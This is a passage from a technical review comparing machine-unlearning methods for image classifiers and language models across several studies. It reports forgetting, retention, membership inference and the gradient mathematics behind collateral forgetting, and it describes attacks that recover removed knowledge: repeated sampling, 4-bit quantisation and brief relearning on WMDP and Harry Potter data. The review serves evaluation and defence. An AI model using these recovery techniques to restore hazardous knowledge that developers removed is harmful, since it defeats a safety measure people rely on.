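| SCRUB | 93.3% | 100% | 83.6% | 0% |
| SSD | 50.1% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| PGU | 92.8% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 85.1% |
| FCS | 92.3% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 0% |
| MSG | 84.2% | 87.9% | 77.3% | 10.5% |
| CT | 65.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% | 3.4% |

SCRUB, which trains a network to agree with the original model on retain images and disagree on forget images, removed a whole category almost perfectly. When the task was to forget 1,000 random images, it still classified all of them correctly, so it showed no measurable forgetting. SSD, which uses a weight-sensitivity measure called Fisher information, also removed the category well but lost almost half its test accuracy in the random-image task. PGU, a method based on projected gradients, came fairly close to the retrained model on random images but still recognised 85% of the category it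 was supposed to forget.

CT fell from one of the best methods in *Deep Unlearn* to one of the worst here, most likely because of tuning. The published settings for CT and MSG presumably suited the competition's face images. A method that must be retuned for every data set is much less useful to a hospital with one model and no retrained copy to tune against.

### Forgetting, privacy and retention in MUSE

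In the earliest of the four language-model comparisons, from 2024, Lee and colleagues used MUSE to score eight methods on verbatim memory, answers to questions, privacy and retention. Six of the methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each alone or with one of two retain losses. The other two first train the model further on the forget set until it overfits. *Task vectors* then subtract the resulting change in the weights from the original model. *Who's Harry Potter* keeps the original weights and shifts the model's word probabilities away from those of the overfitted copy.

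The scores below are for the news articles. The best score is the one closest to the retrained model's, except on retention, where higher is better.

| Method | Verbatim continuation | Forget questions | Privacy leakage | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent + training loss on retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
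| NPO + divergence from original on retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6% | 28.3 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

Task vectors removed almost nothing, so the model kept all the knowledge it was meant to retain. Gradient ascent with a retain loss brought the score on the forget questions close to the retrained model's, but it halved the score on the retain questions and overshot the privacy target by 108 points. NPO with the divergence term preserved much more of the knowledge meant to be retained, but it also left in the model a good deal of information about the articles it was supposed to remove.

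The pattern was similar on the Harry Potter books. NPO with the divergence term came close to the retrained model on both forgetting tests (17.0 against 14.3 for continuations and 25.0 against 28.9 for questions), but it scored only 44.6 on retention, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model. Across both data sets, none of the 16 results fell within the ±5% that Lee and colleagues accept for privacy.

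They also tested larger and repeated unlearning requests, which a hospital would have to expect. Retention got worse when they increased the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. It also fell markedly when they split the larger set into four successive requests. These tests used one 7-billion-weight model per data set and a single learning rate, so better tuning might have improved some results.

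### Multi-hop questions and recovery without further training

MUSE asks about forgotten facts directly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, also used *multi-hop* questions, in which the forgotten fact is one step in an argument. If a model has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, for instance, it shouldn't know on which continent he held citizenship. GPT-4o wrote six kinds of question:

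- **Chain:** two facts in a row, as in the citizenship question.
- **Rule and case:** what does Harry Potter have to catch, given that he is a Seeker?
- **Another name:** a question about a person or thing under an alias.
- **Shared property:** what do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (Both are owls.)
- **Elimination:** who is the Minister for Magic, if it isn't Scrimgeour?
- **Backward reasoning:** if all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and somebody doesn't, what follows about that person?

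Of these questions, 3,000 were about facts from MQuAKE, a data set of world knowledge, and 300 were about the Harry Potter books. Qian and colleagues tested six methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. Four were gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and task vectors. The fifth, PALU, makes the model's most likely next tokens equally likely at the points where a sensitive answer begins. The sixth, attention shifting, trains the model to pay less attention to the important words in the texts it should forget.

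They used three scores:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

robustness = 1 − highest recovery rate

utility = reasoning score after unlearning / reasoning score before

The *recovery rate* is the share of successfully forgotten questions that the model answers correctly under attack. The first attack samples five answers and succeeds if any is right. The second repeats the question's key words, and the third stores the weights at 4-bit precision, which can round away small changes made by unlearning. None of the three trains the model further, so the recovery rate doesn't measure resistance to relearning. The reasoning score comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks on logic, arithmetic and similar subjects.

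On MQuAKE with the Llama model, PALU reached a forget quality of 93.0% and a robustness of 87.1% but kept only 49.9% of the original reasoning score. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but forgot little, and attacks recovered much of what it had forgotten. Task vectors fell between the two. They did better than on MUSE, perhaps because Qian and colleagues also tried subtracting the change in the weights at four times the usual strength.

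PALU's robustness didn't carry over to the other two models. These figures follow from the highest recovery rate for each method:

| Method | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALU | 87.1% | 38.4% | 52.7% |
| RMU | 23.7% | 64.5% | 57.9% |
| Task vectors | 52.9% | 32.7% | 43.2% |
| Attention shifting | 21.1% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| NPO | 17.7% | 17.9% | 12.6% |
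| Gradient ascent | 11.5% | 16.0% | 5.0% |

RMU was the most robust method on both Qwen models but was well behind on Llama. Testing with a single attack can also make a method look much more robust than it is. With attention shifting on the largest model, repeating key words recovered nothing and lowering the model's precision recovered at most 4%, but sampling five answers recovered 90.8%.

Multi-hop questions often recovered more forgotten knowledge than direct ones. Under the sampling attack on Llama, for example, the recovery rate for gradient ascent was 42.4% on direct questions and 56.3% on multi-hop questions. But some multi-hop questions, such as those asking for a continent, have so few plausible answers that a model with five attempts could easily guess the right one.

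Forget quality also varied widely with the kind of question. On Llama it ranged from 33% to 89% for gradient ascent, from 27% to 63% for NPO and from 7% to 88% for RMU. PALU's scores ran from 81% on shared properties to −26% on rules and cases, where a negative score means accuracy rose after unlearning. Qian and colleagues don't say which data set this breakdown covers. It is probably the Harry Potter data, because PALU scores only 21% on the direct questions, which doesn't fit its 93.0% on MQuAKE. If so, PALU made the same model forget nearly everything from one data set and rather little from the other.

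Not all of this variation comes from leftover knowledge. A reader who has never heard of Dumbledore can answer the backward-reasoning example, because the question contains both premises. A correct answer shows only that the model can still reason. Qian and colleagues have no model retrained without the forgotten facts, so they can't measure how many questions such a model could answer. Their forget quality score is still highest when the model gets every question wrong.

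They describe the three scores as an "impossible triangle", in which raising one lowers another. Their evidence is one tuned setting per method for each model. A weaker setting of PALU might have kept most of the model's reasoning ability and still forgotten more than RMU did, but one setting isn't enough to tell. The results do establish that none of the six methods, as tuned, scored well on all three.

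### Multiple-choice and written answers

Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on WMDP's biology questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Five lower the probability of the target text: gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO designed to resist further training. Four, including RMU, scramble the model's internal representations. Three, including direct preference optimization (DPO), train the model to refuse.

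NPO and RMU look equally good at forgetting on multiple-choice questions, with 28% and 27% correct, both close to chance. But on MMLU, the general exam, NPO scored 46% and RMU 60%. Asked about RNA viruses, the NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over, while the RMU model wrote a grammatical phrase that made no sense. NPO had pushed the model's scores for the answers A, B, C and D close to zero and made meaningless tokens far more likely. RMU had kept those four scores at roughly their normal size but changed their order.

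Fan and colleagues therefore added tests in which the model has to write. To test forgetting, a second model judges whether the written answer implies the correct one. The retention tests cover following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. NPO did far worse than RMU on these written retention tests, although the two had similar averages on the multiple-choice ones. DPO had seemed poor at forgetting on multiple choice and no better than the others at retention, but it did better on written forgetting and stayed close to the original model on written retention.

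The written test of forgetting is less free than it sounds. Each prompt begins with two examples in which the answer is a letter and the text of an option, so the model is still choosing among four possibilities. The team also tested NPO and RMU on questions about Harry Potter from MUSE, which do require the model to produce its own answer:

| Method and precision | Forget questions | Retain questions |
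|---|---|---|
| NPO, full precision | 2.1 | 55.3 |
| NPO, 4 bits | 30.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU, full precision | 24.4 | 59.6 |
| RMU, 4 bits | 8.2 | 25.8 |

Compared with the retrained model in MUSE, which scored 28.9 on the forget questions, NPO at full precision forgot far too much and RMU came fairly close. Lower precision reversed most of NPO's effect. It also made RMU look better at forgetting, but only because the whole model got worse, as the retain score shows. On WMDP, however, 4-bit storage left NPO's forget score at 28% and changed RMU's by one point. So a method can pass the precision test on one benchmark and fail it on another.

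When Fan and colleagues averaged the multiple-choice and written scores, the representation-scrambling methods balanced forgetting and retention best, followed by refusal training and then the probability-lowering methods. The best representation-scrambling method was RMU, the best refusal-training method was DPO, and the best probability-lowering method was SimNPO.

Training the unlearned models further changed the ranking. One test trained each model for 100 steps on the forget set. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted this relearning better than RMU or the refusal methods without special protection. The other test trained the models for 250 steps on unrelated tasks, such as solving mathematics problems and judging whether a film review is positive. After this training, RMU suppressed the forgotten answers better than NPO, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy. So a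 developer worried about deliberate attacks would choose a different method from a developer whose customers will adapt the model for ordinary work.

Three of the four methods built to resist further training improved on both tests. One of them, TAR, adds protection to a method like RMU by simulating attacks during training, but the resulting model lost much of its ability on the written retention tasks.

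The probability-lowering methods also best resisted prompts designed to get around unlearning. Fan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the methods had damaged the models' ability to write. Such damage could also partly explain their resistance to relearning, since a model that has lost much of its general ability may need more than 100 steps before it can answer anything well.

### When resistance comes from collapse

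Ataee and Triantafillou provide direct evidence for this. Their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, measures where unlearning changes a model and then tests whether relearning reverses those changes. They applied it to twelve unlearning methods and four language models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

The measure starts with how sensitive the model's loss on some set of texts is to each weight:

sensitivity of weight i = average over the texts of (∂loss/∂wᵢ)²

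The derivative ∂loss/∂wᵢ is how quickly the loss changes when weight i moves a little. Taking the sensitivities of all the weights together as one long list, the shift caused by unlearning is

shift = ‖list after − list before‖ / ‖list before‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 3.5 afterwards, the shift would be 0.5/5, or 10%.

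Ataee and Triantafillou compute this shift separately for forget texts, for texts on adjacent knowledge, and for general text from Wikipedia. They then put each result into the first of four classes that fits:

1. **No effect:** all three shifts are below 1.5%.
2. **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two.
3. **Partly localised:** the shift is larger on forget texts than on adjacent texts.
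4. **Mostly collateral:** the shift is at least as large on adjacent texts as on forget texts.

They chose the three-quarters threshold after seeing the results, but among the WMDP results where the model changed, none lay between 0.66 and 0.85, so any cut-off in that gap would give the same classes. All four classes occurred on WMDP with a Llama model of 8 billion weights. Accuracy lost is a percentage of the starting accuracy. The adjacent questions are the MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security.

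| Method | Class | Shift: forget / adjacent / general | Accuracy lost: forget / adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | No effect | 0.03% / 0.03% / 0.23% | −0.5% / 0% |
| RMU | Partly localised | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.2% | 48% / 28% |
| NPO | Mostly collateral | 6.1% / 12.2% / 1.9% | 29% / 16% |
| DPO | Mostly collateral | 7.6% / 17.8% / 0.2% | 9% / 7% |
| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 2.8% / 4.7% / 11.4% | 55% / 59% |

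Of the twelve methods, only RMU was classed as partly localised on this model, and it still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on adjacent subjects. General reasoning tests, such as the one on which RMU kept 99.2%, don't measure that loss.

For the relearning test, Ataee and Triantafillou trained the models for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. RMU's accuracy on the forget questions rose by 27 percentage points, nearly as much as it had lost. The methods that dropped to chance lost between 55% and 59% of their starting accuracy, which implies that the models started at a little under 60% and that RMU lost about 28 points.

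Relearning restored at most 1.2 points for gradient ascent, gradient difference and a third destructive method, LoKU+FILA. These methods had reduced scores on the forget questions to chance and lowered them just as much on adjacent subjects, and the short retraining wasn't enough to repair the damage. The three would still rank as the most secure in a table that showed only the forget score before and after relearning. RSV and the two other methods in the no-effect class also regained almost nothing, because they hadn't made the model forget anything.

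This probably explains at least part of why gradient difference did well on relearning in Fan and colleagues' comparison. It explains less about NPO, which TRIAGE doesn't class as destructive. Ataee and Triantafillou put NPO among five methods that regained between 6 and 30 points. Even a regain near 6 points doesn't necessarily mean a method is secure. DPO, for example, had removed only 9% of the starting accuracy, so there was little to regain.

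The sensitivity measure can't show that knowledge has gone. Across the twelve methods, the difference between its shifts on forget and adjacent texts was also almost unrelated to the corresponding difference in lost accuracy (correlation −0.13). DPO, for example, had the largest shift on adjacent texts but one of the smallest losses in accuracy there. The measure may be detecting damage that the questions miss, or changes that don't affect the answers.

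The same method can also fall into different classes depending on the model and the target. RMU had no effect on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its effect on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, was mostly collateral. NPO's effect was mostly collateral on WMDP, but when the target was the Harry Potter books, it changed the Llama model almost exclusively on the forget texts, with shifts of 13.29% there and 0.03% on adjacent texts. Ataee and Triantafillou list one set of training settings per method, so some of the differences between models may arise only because the same settings were too weak for one model and too strong for another.

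### Methods against goals

The next table combines the results of all six comparisons. "Not tested" means that none of them covers that goal for that method. The first six rows are for language models and the last three are for image classifiers.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Multi-hop questions | Membership inference | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Strong, often excessive | Poor, with frequent collapse | Uneven | Fails, or nearly passes through collapse | Regains little after collapse |
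| NPO | Strong, often excessive | Poor alone, moderate with a retain loss | Uneven | Fails | Better than RMU, but incomplete |
| RMU | Strong on WMDP, weak on MQuAKE | Good in general, poor on adjacent subjects | Uneven | Not tested | Fails |
| Task vectors | None on MUSE news, moderate on MQuAKE | Good on MUSE news, moderate on MQuAKE | Uneven | Fails | Not tested |
| PALU | Strong on MQuAKE with one model | Half of reasoning score lost | Uneven | Not tested | Not tested |
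| DPO with refusals | Weak on multiple choice, better in writing | Good | Not tested | Not tested | Weaker than NPO |
| CT | Close to retraining when tuned | Close when tuned, poor at published settings | Not tested | Passes when tuned | Not tested |
| MSG | Excessive on CIFAR-100 | Usually good when tuned, poor on CIFAR-100 | Not tested | Passes when tuned | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | Close to retraining when tuned | Close when tuned | Not tested | Mostly passes | Not tested |

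## Why does forgetting damage knowledge that should be kept?

A neural network doesn't store each fact in a separate place, so an unlearning algorithm has to change weights that the model's other knowledge also depends on. *Collateral forgetting* is the loss of knowledge that the model should have kept. Some of it comes from overlap between the forget set and the retain set, and some comes from algorithms that keep changing the weights long after the model has forgotten the target.

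### What one step does to the retain set

Take the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), and measure it separately on the two sets. Forgetting means raising the loss on the forget set, and retention means keeping the loss on the retain set low. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the two gradients g_f (forget) and g_r (retain). If an algorithm changes the weights by a small amount Δw, then approximately

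change in loss on the forget set = g_f · Δw

change in loss on the retain set = g_r · Δw

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Gradient ascent moves the weights by Δw = η g_f, where η is a small learning rate, so

change in loss on the retain set = η (g_r · g_f)

If the gradients on the forget set and the retain set point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and forgetting damages retention. If the dot product is zero, forgetting has no effect on the retain set, and if it is negative, forgetting improves retention.

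Suppose two of the hospital's patients have the same rare disease. The model probably uses many of the same weights to predict both records, so their gradients are similar, and raising the loss on one record raises it on the other. A flu patient's record has less in common with either, so its loss rises less. Collateral forgetting is therefore usually worst for knowledge closely related to what is being removed.

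An average over the retain set can hide the damage. For example, if 10 of 10,000 retained records have gradients whose dot product with the forget gradient is 0.9, and the other 9,990 have a dot product of −0.01, the average is about −0.009. A step of gradient ascent on the forget set then slightly improves the average retain loss while making the model much worse on the 10 similar records. A retain loss averaged over all 10,000 records therefore gives those 10 almost no protection.

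### The least damage a step can do

Gradient ascent is only one way to raise the loss on the forget set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out which step does so at the lowest cost. They require the step to raise the loss on the forget set by at least Q and limit its length to R:

minimise g_r · Δw, subject to g_f · Δw ≥ Q and ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

When the two gradients point in sufficiently opposite directions, ordinary training on the retain set already achieves the required forgetting. Otherwise the best step has two parts. One part follows g_f just far enough to gain Q. The other uses up the remaining length by moving against g⊥, the part of the retain gradient at right angles to g_f. That sideways movement lowers the loss on the retain set without undoing any forgetting. The total change in the loss on the retain set is

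(g_r · g_f) Q/‖g_f‖² − ‖g⊥‖ √(R² − Q²/‖g_f‖²)

Take gradients of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5, and let R = 0.1 and Q = 0.05. Following g_f for a distance of 0.05 raises the loss on the retain set by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The length left over is √(0.01 − 0.0025), or about 0.087, and g⊥ has length √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. The sideways movement therefore lowers the loss on the retain set by 0.075, and the step as a whole lowers it by 0.05. Other dot products give these results:

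| Dot product of the gradients | Best achievable change in loss on the retain set |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.100 |
| 0 | −0.087 |
| 0.5 | −0.050 |
| 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.007 |
| 1 | +0.050 |

Damage becomes unavoidable when the dot product exceeds

√(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

which in this example is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87.

This threshold depends on how much forgetting the developer demands from one step. At a dot product of 0.9, increasing forgetting by 0.05 in one step must reduce retention, but an increase of up to about 0.044 need not. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small step improves both goals, so a loss of retention is unavoidable only when the developer demands too much forgetting from one step.

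The result also holds only near the current weights, because it treats the loss as a straight line around them. That is accurate for one small step, and Chen and colleagues estimate the error at under 1% with their learning rate. But unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change after each one. In their experiments the dot product grew as unlearning went on, so a request can start below the threshold and cross it later. The formula also doesn't rule out a better model farther from the current weights. When the goal is to remove training examples, the model retrained without them is usually such a model.

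Chen and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 by varying the mix of images in the forget set, from one whole category to a random sample of all ten. The estimated dot product had a correlation of about 0.99 with the mix. When the forget set was a whole category, gradient difference and their own method, HAMU, both raised the loss on the forget set and lowered it on the retain set. When three quarters of the forget set came from the random sample, only HAMU could noticeably improve one goal without harming the other. With a fully random forget set, no method could raise one loss without raising the other.

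That last case is less worrying than it looks, because even a classifier retrained without a random forget set recognises most of the images in it. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting by how much the loss on the forget set rises, without comparing it with a retrained model's loss. For their hardest request, a large rise would therefore be a mistake.

The conflict may be much weaker in a language model. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on a version of TOFU and measured an average gradient dot product of 0.0004. Adding paraphrases of the forget set to the retain set raised it only to 0.0006. Both values are far below the threshold of 0.87, although the comparison is rough because the threshold is lower for gradients shorter than 1. Yet gradient ascent cut the share of tokens this model predicted correctly in the retained answers from 92.4% to 0.2%. A slight overlap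 between gradients can't easily explain so large a drop.

### Why gradient ascent runs away

One explanation is that gradient ascent pushes harder as the model forgets. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the score down with a force of 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%. Because the force is greatest when there is almost nothing left to forget, further steps keep changing the weights and put retained knowledge at risk for no useful gain.

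NPO multiplies this force by a weight, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. The weight shrinks as r falls. Suppose an answer consists of one token that started at 90%, and β = 1. When its probability reaches 1%, r is about 0.011 and the weight is about 0.022. The force is then about 0.02, compared with 0.99 under gradient ascent.

With β = 0.1, the weight at that point would still be 0.78. The weight falls sooner for long answers, because r is the product of the changes in all their tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely, r is about one in a million and the weight is 0.4 even with β = 0.1.

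On a single example, NPO moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent but takes a smaller step. This limits the damage but does not direct the update away from knowledge that should be kept, which is consistent with NPO's poor retention on MUSE when Lee and colleagues used it without a retain loss.

Adding a retain loss doesn't fully solve the problem, because the retain and forget gradients can have very different lengths. A model that fits its retain set well has a short retain gradient, while the forget gradient grows as forgetting proceeds. Suppose the retain gradient g_r has length 1, the forget gradient g_f has length 10 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their dot product is 5. Gradient difference with equal weights takes the step η(g_f − g_r), which changes the retain loss by η(5 − 1) = 4η. The retain loss rises despite the retain term, even though a step in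 another direction would have improved both goals. Chen and colleagues saw a similar imbalance on TOFU. Gradient difference raised the loss by 11.3 on the forget set and by 1.5 on the retain set, and TOFU's model utility fell from 0.78 to 0.19.

### What makes a request hard

Some forget sets are much harder to remove than others, even for the same model and algorithm. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) studied why in image classifiers in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. Their "tug-of-war" score measures how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matches the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test images. It subtracts each of the three accuracy gaps from 1 and multiplies the results, so a perfect match scores 1, and gaps of 10, 0 and 5 percentage points score 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.855.

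One factor they studied is *entanglement*, the overlap between forget and retain data inside the model. They took each image's representation just before the network's last layer and computed

entanglement = spread within each set / distance of the two sets' averages from the overall average

A high value means the two clouds of points largely overlap. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, gradient ascent scored 0.90 on the least entangled forget set and 0.48 on the most entangled. Accuracy on the retain set after unlearning was 98.9% in the first case and 80.4% in the second.

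Overlap is probably only part of the reason. The retrained classifier recognised 92% of the images in the least entangled forget set but only 38% in the most entangled one, so the most entangled set also required much more forgetting. Even a model that had unlearned nothing had a tug-of-war score of 0.92 on the least entangled set and 0.38 on the most entangled. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that the average memorisation score of the forget sets rose with entanglement, from 0.08 to 0.39.

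Memorisation is the other factor in their study, and here they selected the forget sets directly by memorisation score. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a version of gradient difference:

| Memorisation of the forget set | Forget accuracy, retrained model | Forget accuracy, unlearned model | Retain accuracy, unlearned model | Tug-of-war score | Score with no unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
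| Low | 99.7% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 73.6% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| High | 23.4% | 48.4% | 94.9% | 0.66 | 0.23 |

On weakly memorised images, leaving the model unchanged scores slightly better than using this method. On strongly memorised images, the method has to lower forget accuracy from 100% to 23%, but it achieves only two thirds of that reduction and loses 5 points of retain accuracy.

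Methods that train on wrong labels showed the reverse pattern. SalUn, which relabels the forget images at random and updates only the weights most sensitive to them, scored 0.77 on the weakly memorised set and 0.89 on the strongly memorised one. It always sharply lowers accuracy on the forget images, which helps only when the retrained model's accuracy on them is also low.

Zhao and colleagues used this difference to build a combined procedure. They left the weakly memorised third of the forget set alone, fine-tuned the model on the retain set to remove the middle third, and applied SalUn to the most strongly memorised third. This procedure scored 0.97 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85 for the best single method applied to the whole forget set. Dividing the images into random thirds made most methods worse, so the gain came from sorting them by memorisation. But the team chose the method for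 each third using earlier scores against a retrained model, which a developer normally doesn't have.

### Worst-case forget sets

*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches for the forget set that is hardest to remove, instead of testing particular factors. Every training image gets a selection score between 0 and 1. An inner loop trains a model to forget the images with high scores and keep the others. An outer loop then adjusts the scores to favour images on which the model still has a low loss after unlearning. After about 20 rounds, the images with the highest scores form the worst-case set.

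When the search chose a tenth of CIFAR-10 to forget, a classifier retrained without those images still labelled all of them correctly, compared with 94.7% for a random tenth. The chosen images were easy and redundant. A network trained on the rest of the dataset classified new photographs about as well as networks trained on subsets that other methods had selected for their usefulness. When Fan and colleagues ran the search on portraits labelled by hair colour, it picked many blonde women, a common and easily learned combination in that collection.

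The search looked for images that a model would still classify correctly after unlearning, so it found images that the model could classify correctly without training on them. If unlearning means removing the influence of those examples, there is almost nothing to forget. Fine-tuning on the retain set came slightly closer to the retrained model on the worst-case set than on random images, with an average gap of 1.4 points instead of 2.0.

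A worst-case forget request can make an algorithm forget too much. Boundary shrinking, which relabels each forget image as the most similar wrong category, left retain accuracy at 94% after a random request but at 78% after the worst-case one. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that training a model on a wrong label for one image also makes it more likely to give that label to the image's close neighbours. Their CIFAR-10 results for SalUn don't fit this well, because retain accuracy rose from 91% to almost 100% as entanglement increased. The worst-case results fit it better, since the typical images in those forget sets have many close neighbours in the retain set.

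### Does memorisation make forgetting harder or easier?

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion from Zhao and colleagues: "the more you memorize, the easier you forget". They study a model that has settled at a minimum of its training loss and ask whether unlearning moves it away or whether it slides back. Each step ascends on the forget set with weight α and descends on the retain set with weight 1 − α. Close to the minimum, the average effect of a step is to multiply the model's displacement by

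1 − η(1 − α)H_r + ηαH_f

where H_r and H_f measure how sharply the loss curves upwards on the retain set and the forget set. (In a real network they are matrices, because the curvature differs by direction.) Let η = 0.1 and α = 0.3. In a direction where both curvatures are 1, the factor is 0.96, and after 100 steps the displacement has shrunk to 2% of its original size. In a direction where only the forget set has curvature, the factor is 1.03, and the displacement grows 19-fold. The full analysis also includes the random variation between small batches of data, which can push a model out of a minimum that would otherwise hold it.

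Chang and Khanna use *coherence* to mean the degree to which the examples' curvatures share directions. A model that has learned a common pattern has high coherence, so training on the retain set keeps pulling it back. If the model has instead memorised each example's random peculiarities, coherence is low because those peculiarities have little in common, so the model moves away easily.

They support the link to memorisation with a proof for a small two-layer network whose training examples mix a shared signal with individual noise. The proof is fairly weak evidence, since it compares upper limits on coherence rather than coherence itself, and the limits for very noisy and very clean data differ by at most a factor of two. They also added noise to CIFAR-10 images so that a larger network would memorise more. After 450 steps of unlearning, the loss on the forget set had risen from about 0.002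 to 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with medium noise and 5.6 with the most. The results varied a lot between runs, and only the noisiest setting differs clearly from the others.

The two findings mostly don't conflict, because they define success differently. Chang and Khanna measure how quickly the loss on the forget set rises, while Zhao and colleagues measure how close the result is to a retrained model. Both patterns appear in Zhao's figures. Gradient difference lowered forget accuracy by less than 2 points on weakly memorised images and by more than 50 on strongly memorised ones, so the strongly memorised images were easier to start forgetting. But they also had to lose much more accuracy to match the retrained model, which scored 77 points lower on them than the original model did, and gradient difference fell 25 points short of that drop.

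The theory and evidence on collateral forgetting may still conflict. Chang and Khanna's theory implies that an algorithm can forget without harming the retain set when coherence between the forget and retain sets is low, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw retain accuracy drop most when the algorithm forgot the most memorised images. The algorithm may simply have changed the model more to forget those images. Chang and Khanna's CIFAR-10 test can't resolve this because it recorded only the loss on the forget set. It also made the whole training set noisier, while Zhao and colleagues varied which images to forget from one ordinary model.

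### Can a better choice of step prevent the damage?

A fixed weight λ on the retain loss can't adapt when either the forget gradient or the retain gradient becomes much longer than the other. Several methods therefore compare the two gradients at every step and choose an update direction that should serve both forgetting and retention.

One possible rule, from game theory, is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of both sides' gains. Here the gains are the rise in loss on the forget set and the fall in loss on the retain set. If the two gradients have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, a step of length 0.1 gains 0.05 on each objective. At a dot product of 0.9, each gain drops to 0.022, but neither objective gets worse.

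*Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting* (Hwang and Lim, 2025) introduces CUP, a method that lets the developer choose the balance between forgetting and retention. CUP computes one direction that increases forgetting without changing the loss on the retain set, and another that improves retention without changing forgetting. A setting between 0 and 1 rotates the step from the retention direction to the forgetting direction, and any value in between improves both goals if the step is small enough.

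With HAMU, the developer instead sets the required gain. HAMU-Q requires a minimum rise in loss on the forget set, and HAMU-U requires a minimum improvement on the retain set. In the example with a dot product of 0.5, Nash bargaining, CUP at its midpoint and HAMU-Q with Q = 0.05 all produce the same step, of length 0.1. The rules differ in what the developer has to specify, but the gradients limit what any of them can achieve in a single step.

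Hwang and Lim report that CUP gave a better range of trade-offs than existing methods on several image tasks. They measure this range by *hypervolume*, which for two scores is the area the results cover on a graph. If one setting scores 0.9 for retention and 0.5 for forgetting, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8, the area is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.63. Hypervolume rewards a method for offering a real choice between retention and forgetting. But more forgetting always counts as better, so when forgetting is measured by forget accuracy, a method can gain area by forgetting more than a retrained model would.

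Chen and colleagues compared HAMU with other methods on TOFU. Accuracy here is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the membership test is best at 0.5:

| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Model utility | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.4% | 90.7% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 99.7% | 94.1% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
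| Gradient difference | 76.9% | 48.5% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| PCGrad | 76.9% | 48.5% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| SCRUB | 87.8% | 56.2% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| HAMU-Q | 97.6% | 75.4% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| HAMU-U | 93.1% | 66.3% | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Only the two versions of HAMU forgot something while keeping retain accuracy above its starting point. But they forgot less than gradient difference or SCRUB, so the table doesn't compare retention at equal forgetting. It also doesn't include a retrained model, so we can't tell whether 75% is too high. Some of HAMU's improvement on the retain set must come from extra training on it, since fine-tuning alone raised accuracy even more. Every method used the same learning rate, which may have suited some much better than others.

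PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient before combining them, yet it did no better than gradient difference. If the dot product was already close to zero, there was hardly any conflict to remove. In that case, much of the damage in this test probably came from the size of the forgetting steps, and HAMU-Q's main advantage may be that it requires only a limited amount of forgetting at a time.

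HAMU's guarantee covers each step but not the final model. Smaller batches mean more steps per pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, reducing the batch size from 512 images to 128 lowered accuracy on the forget set from 18% to 0%, but also lowered accuracy on the retain set from 89% to 73%.

A more targeted approach, LOCUS, limits which weights can change and in which direction. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) first find the parts of the network that most affect hazardous answers by swapping internal activations between hazardous prompts and harmless ones on the same topic. They then estimate which directions matter for retained skills and remove those directions from the forgetting gradient, so that, to a first approximation, the remaining update does not affect those skills.

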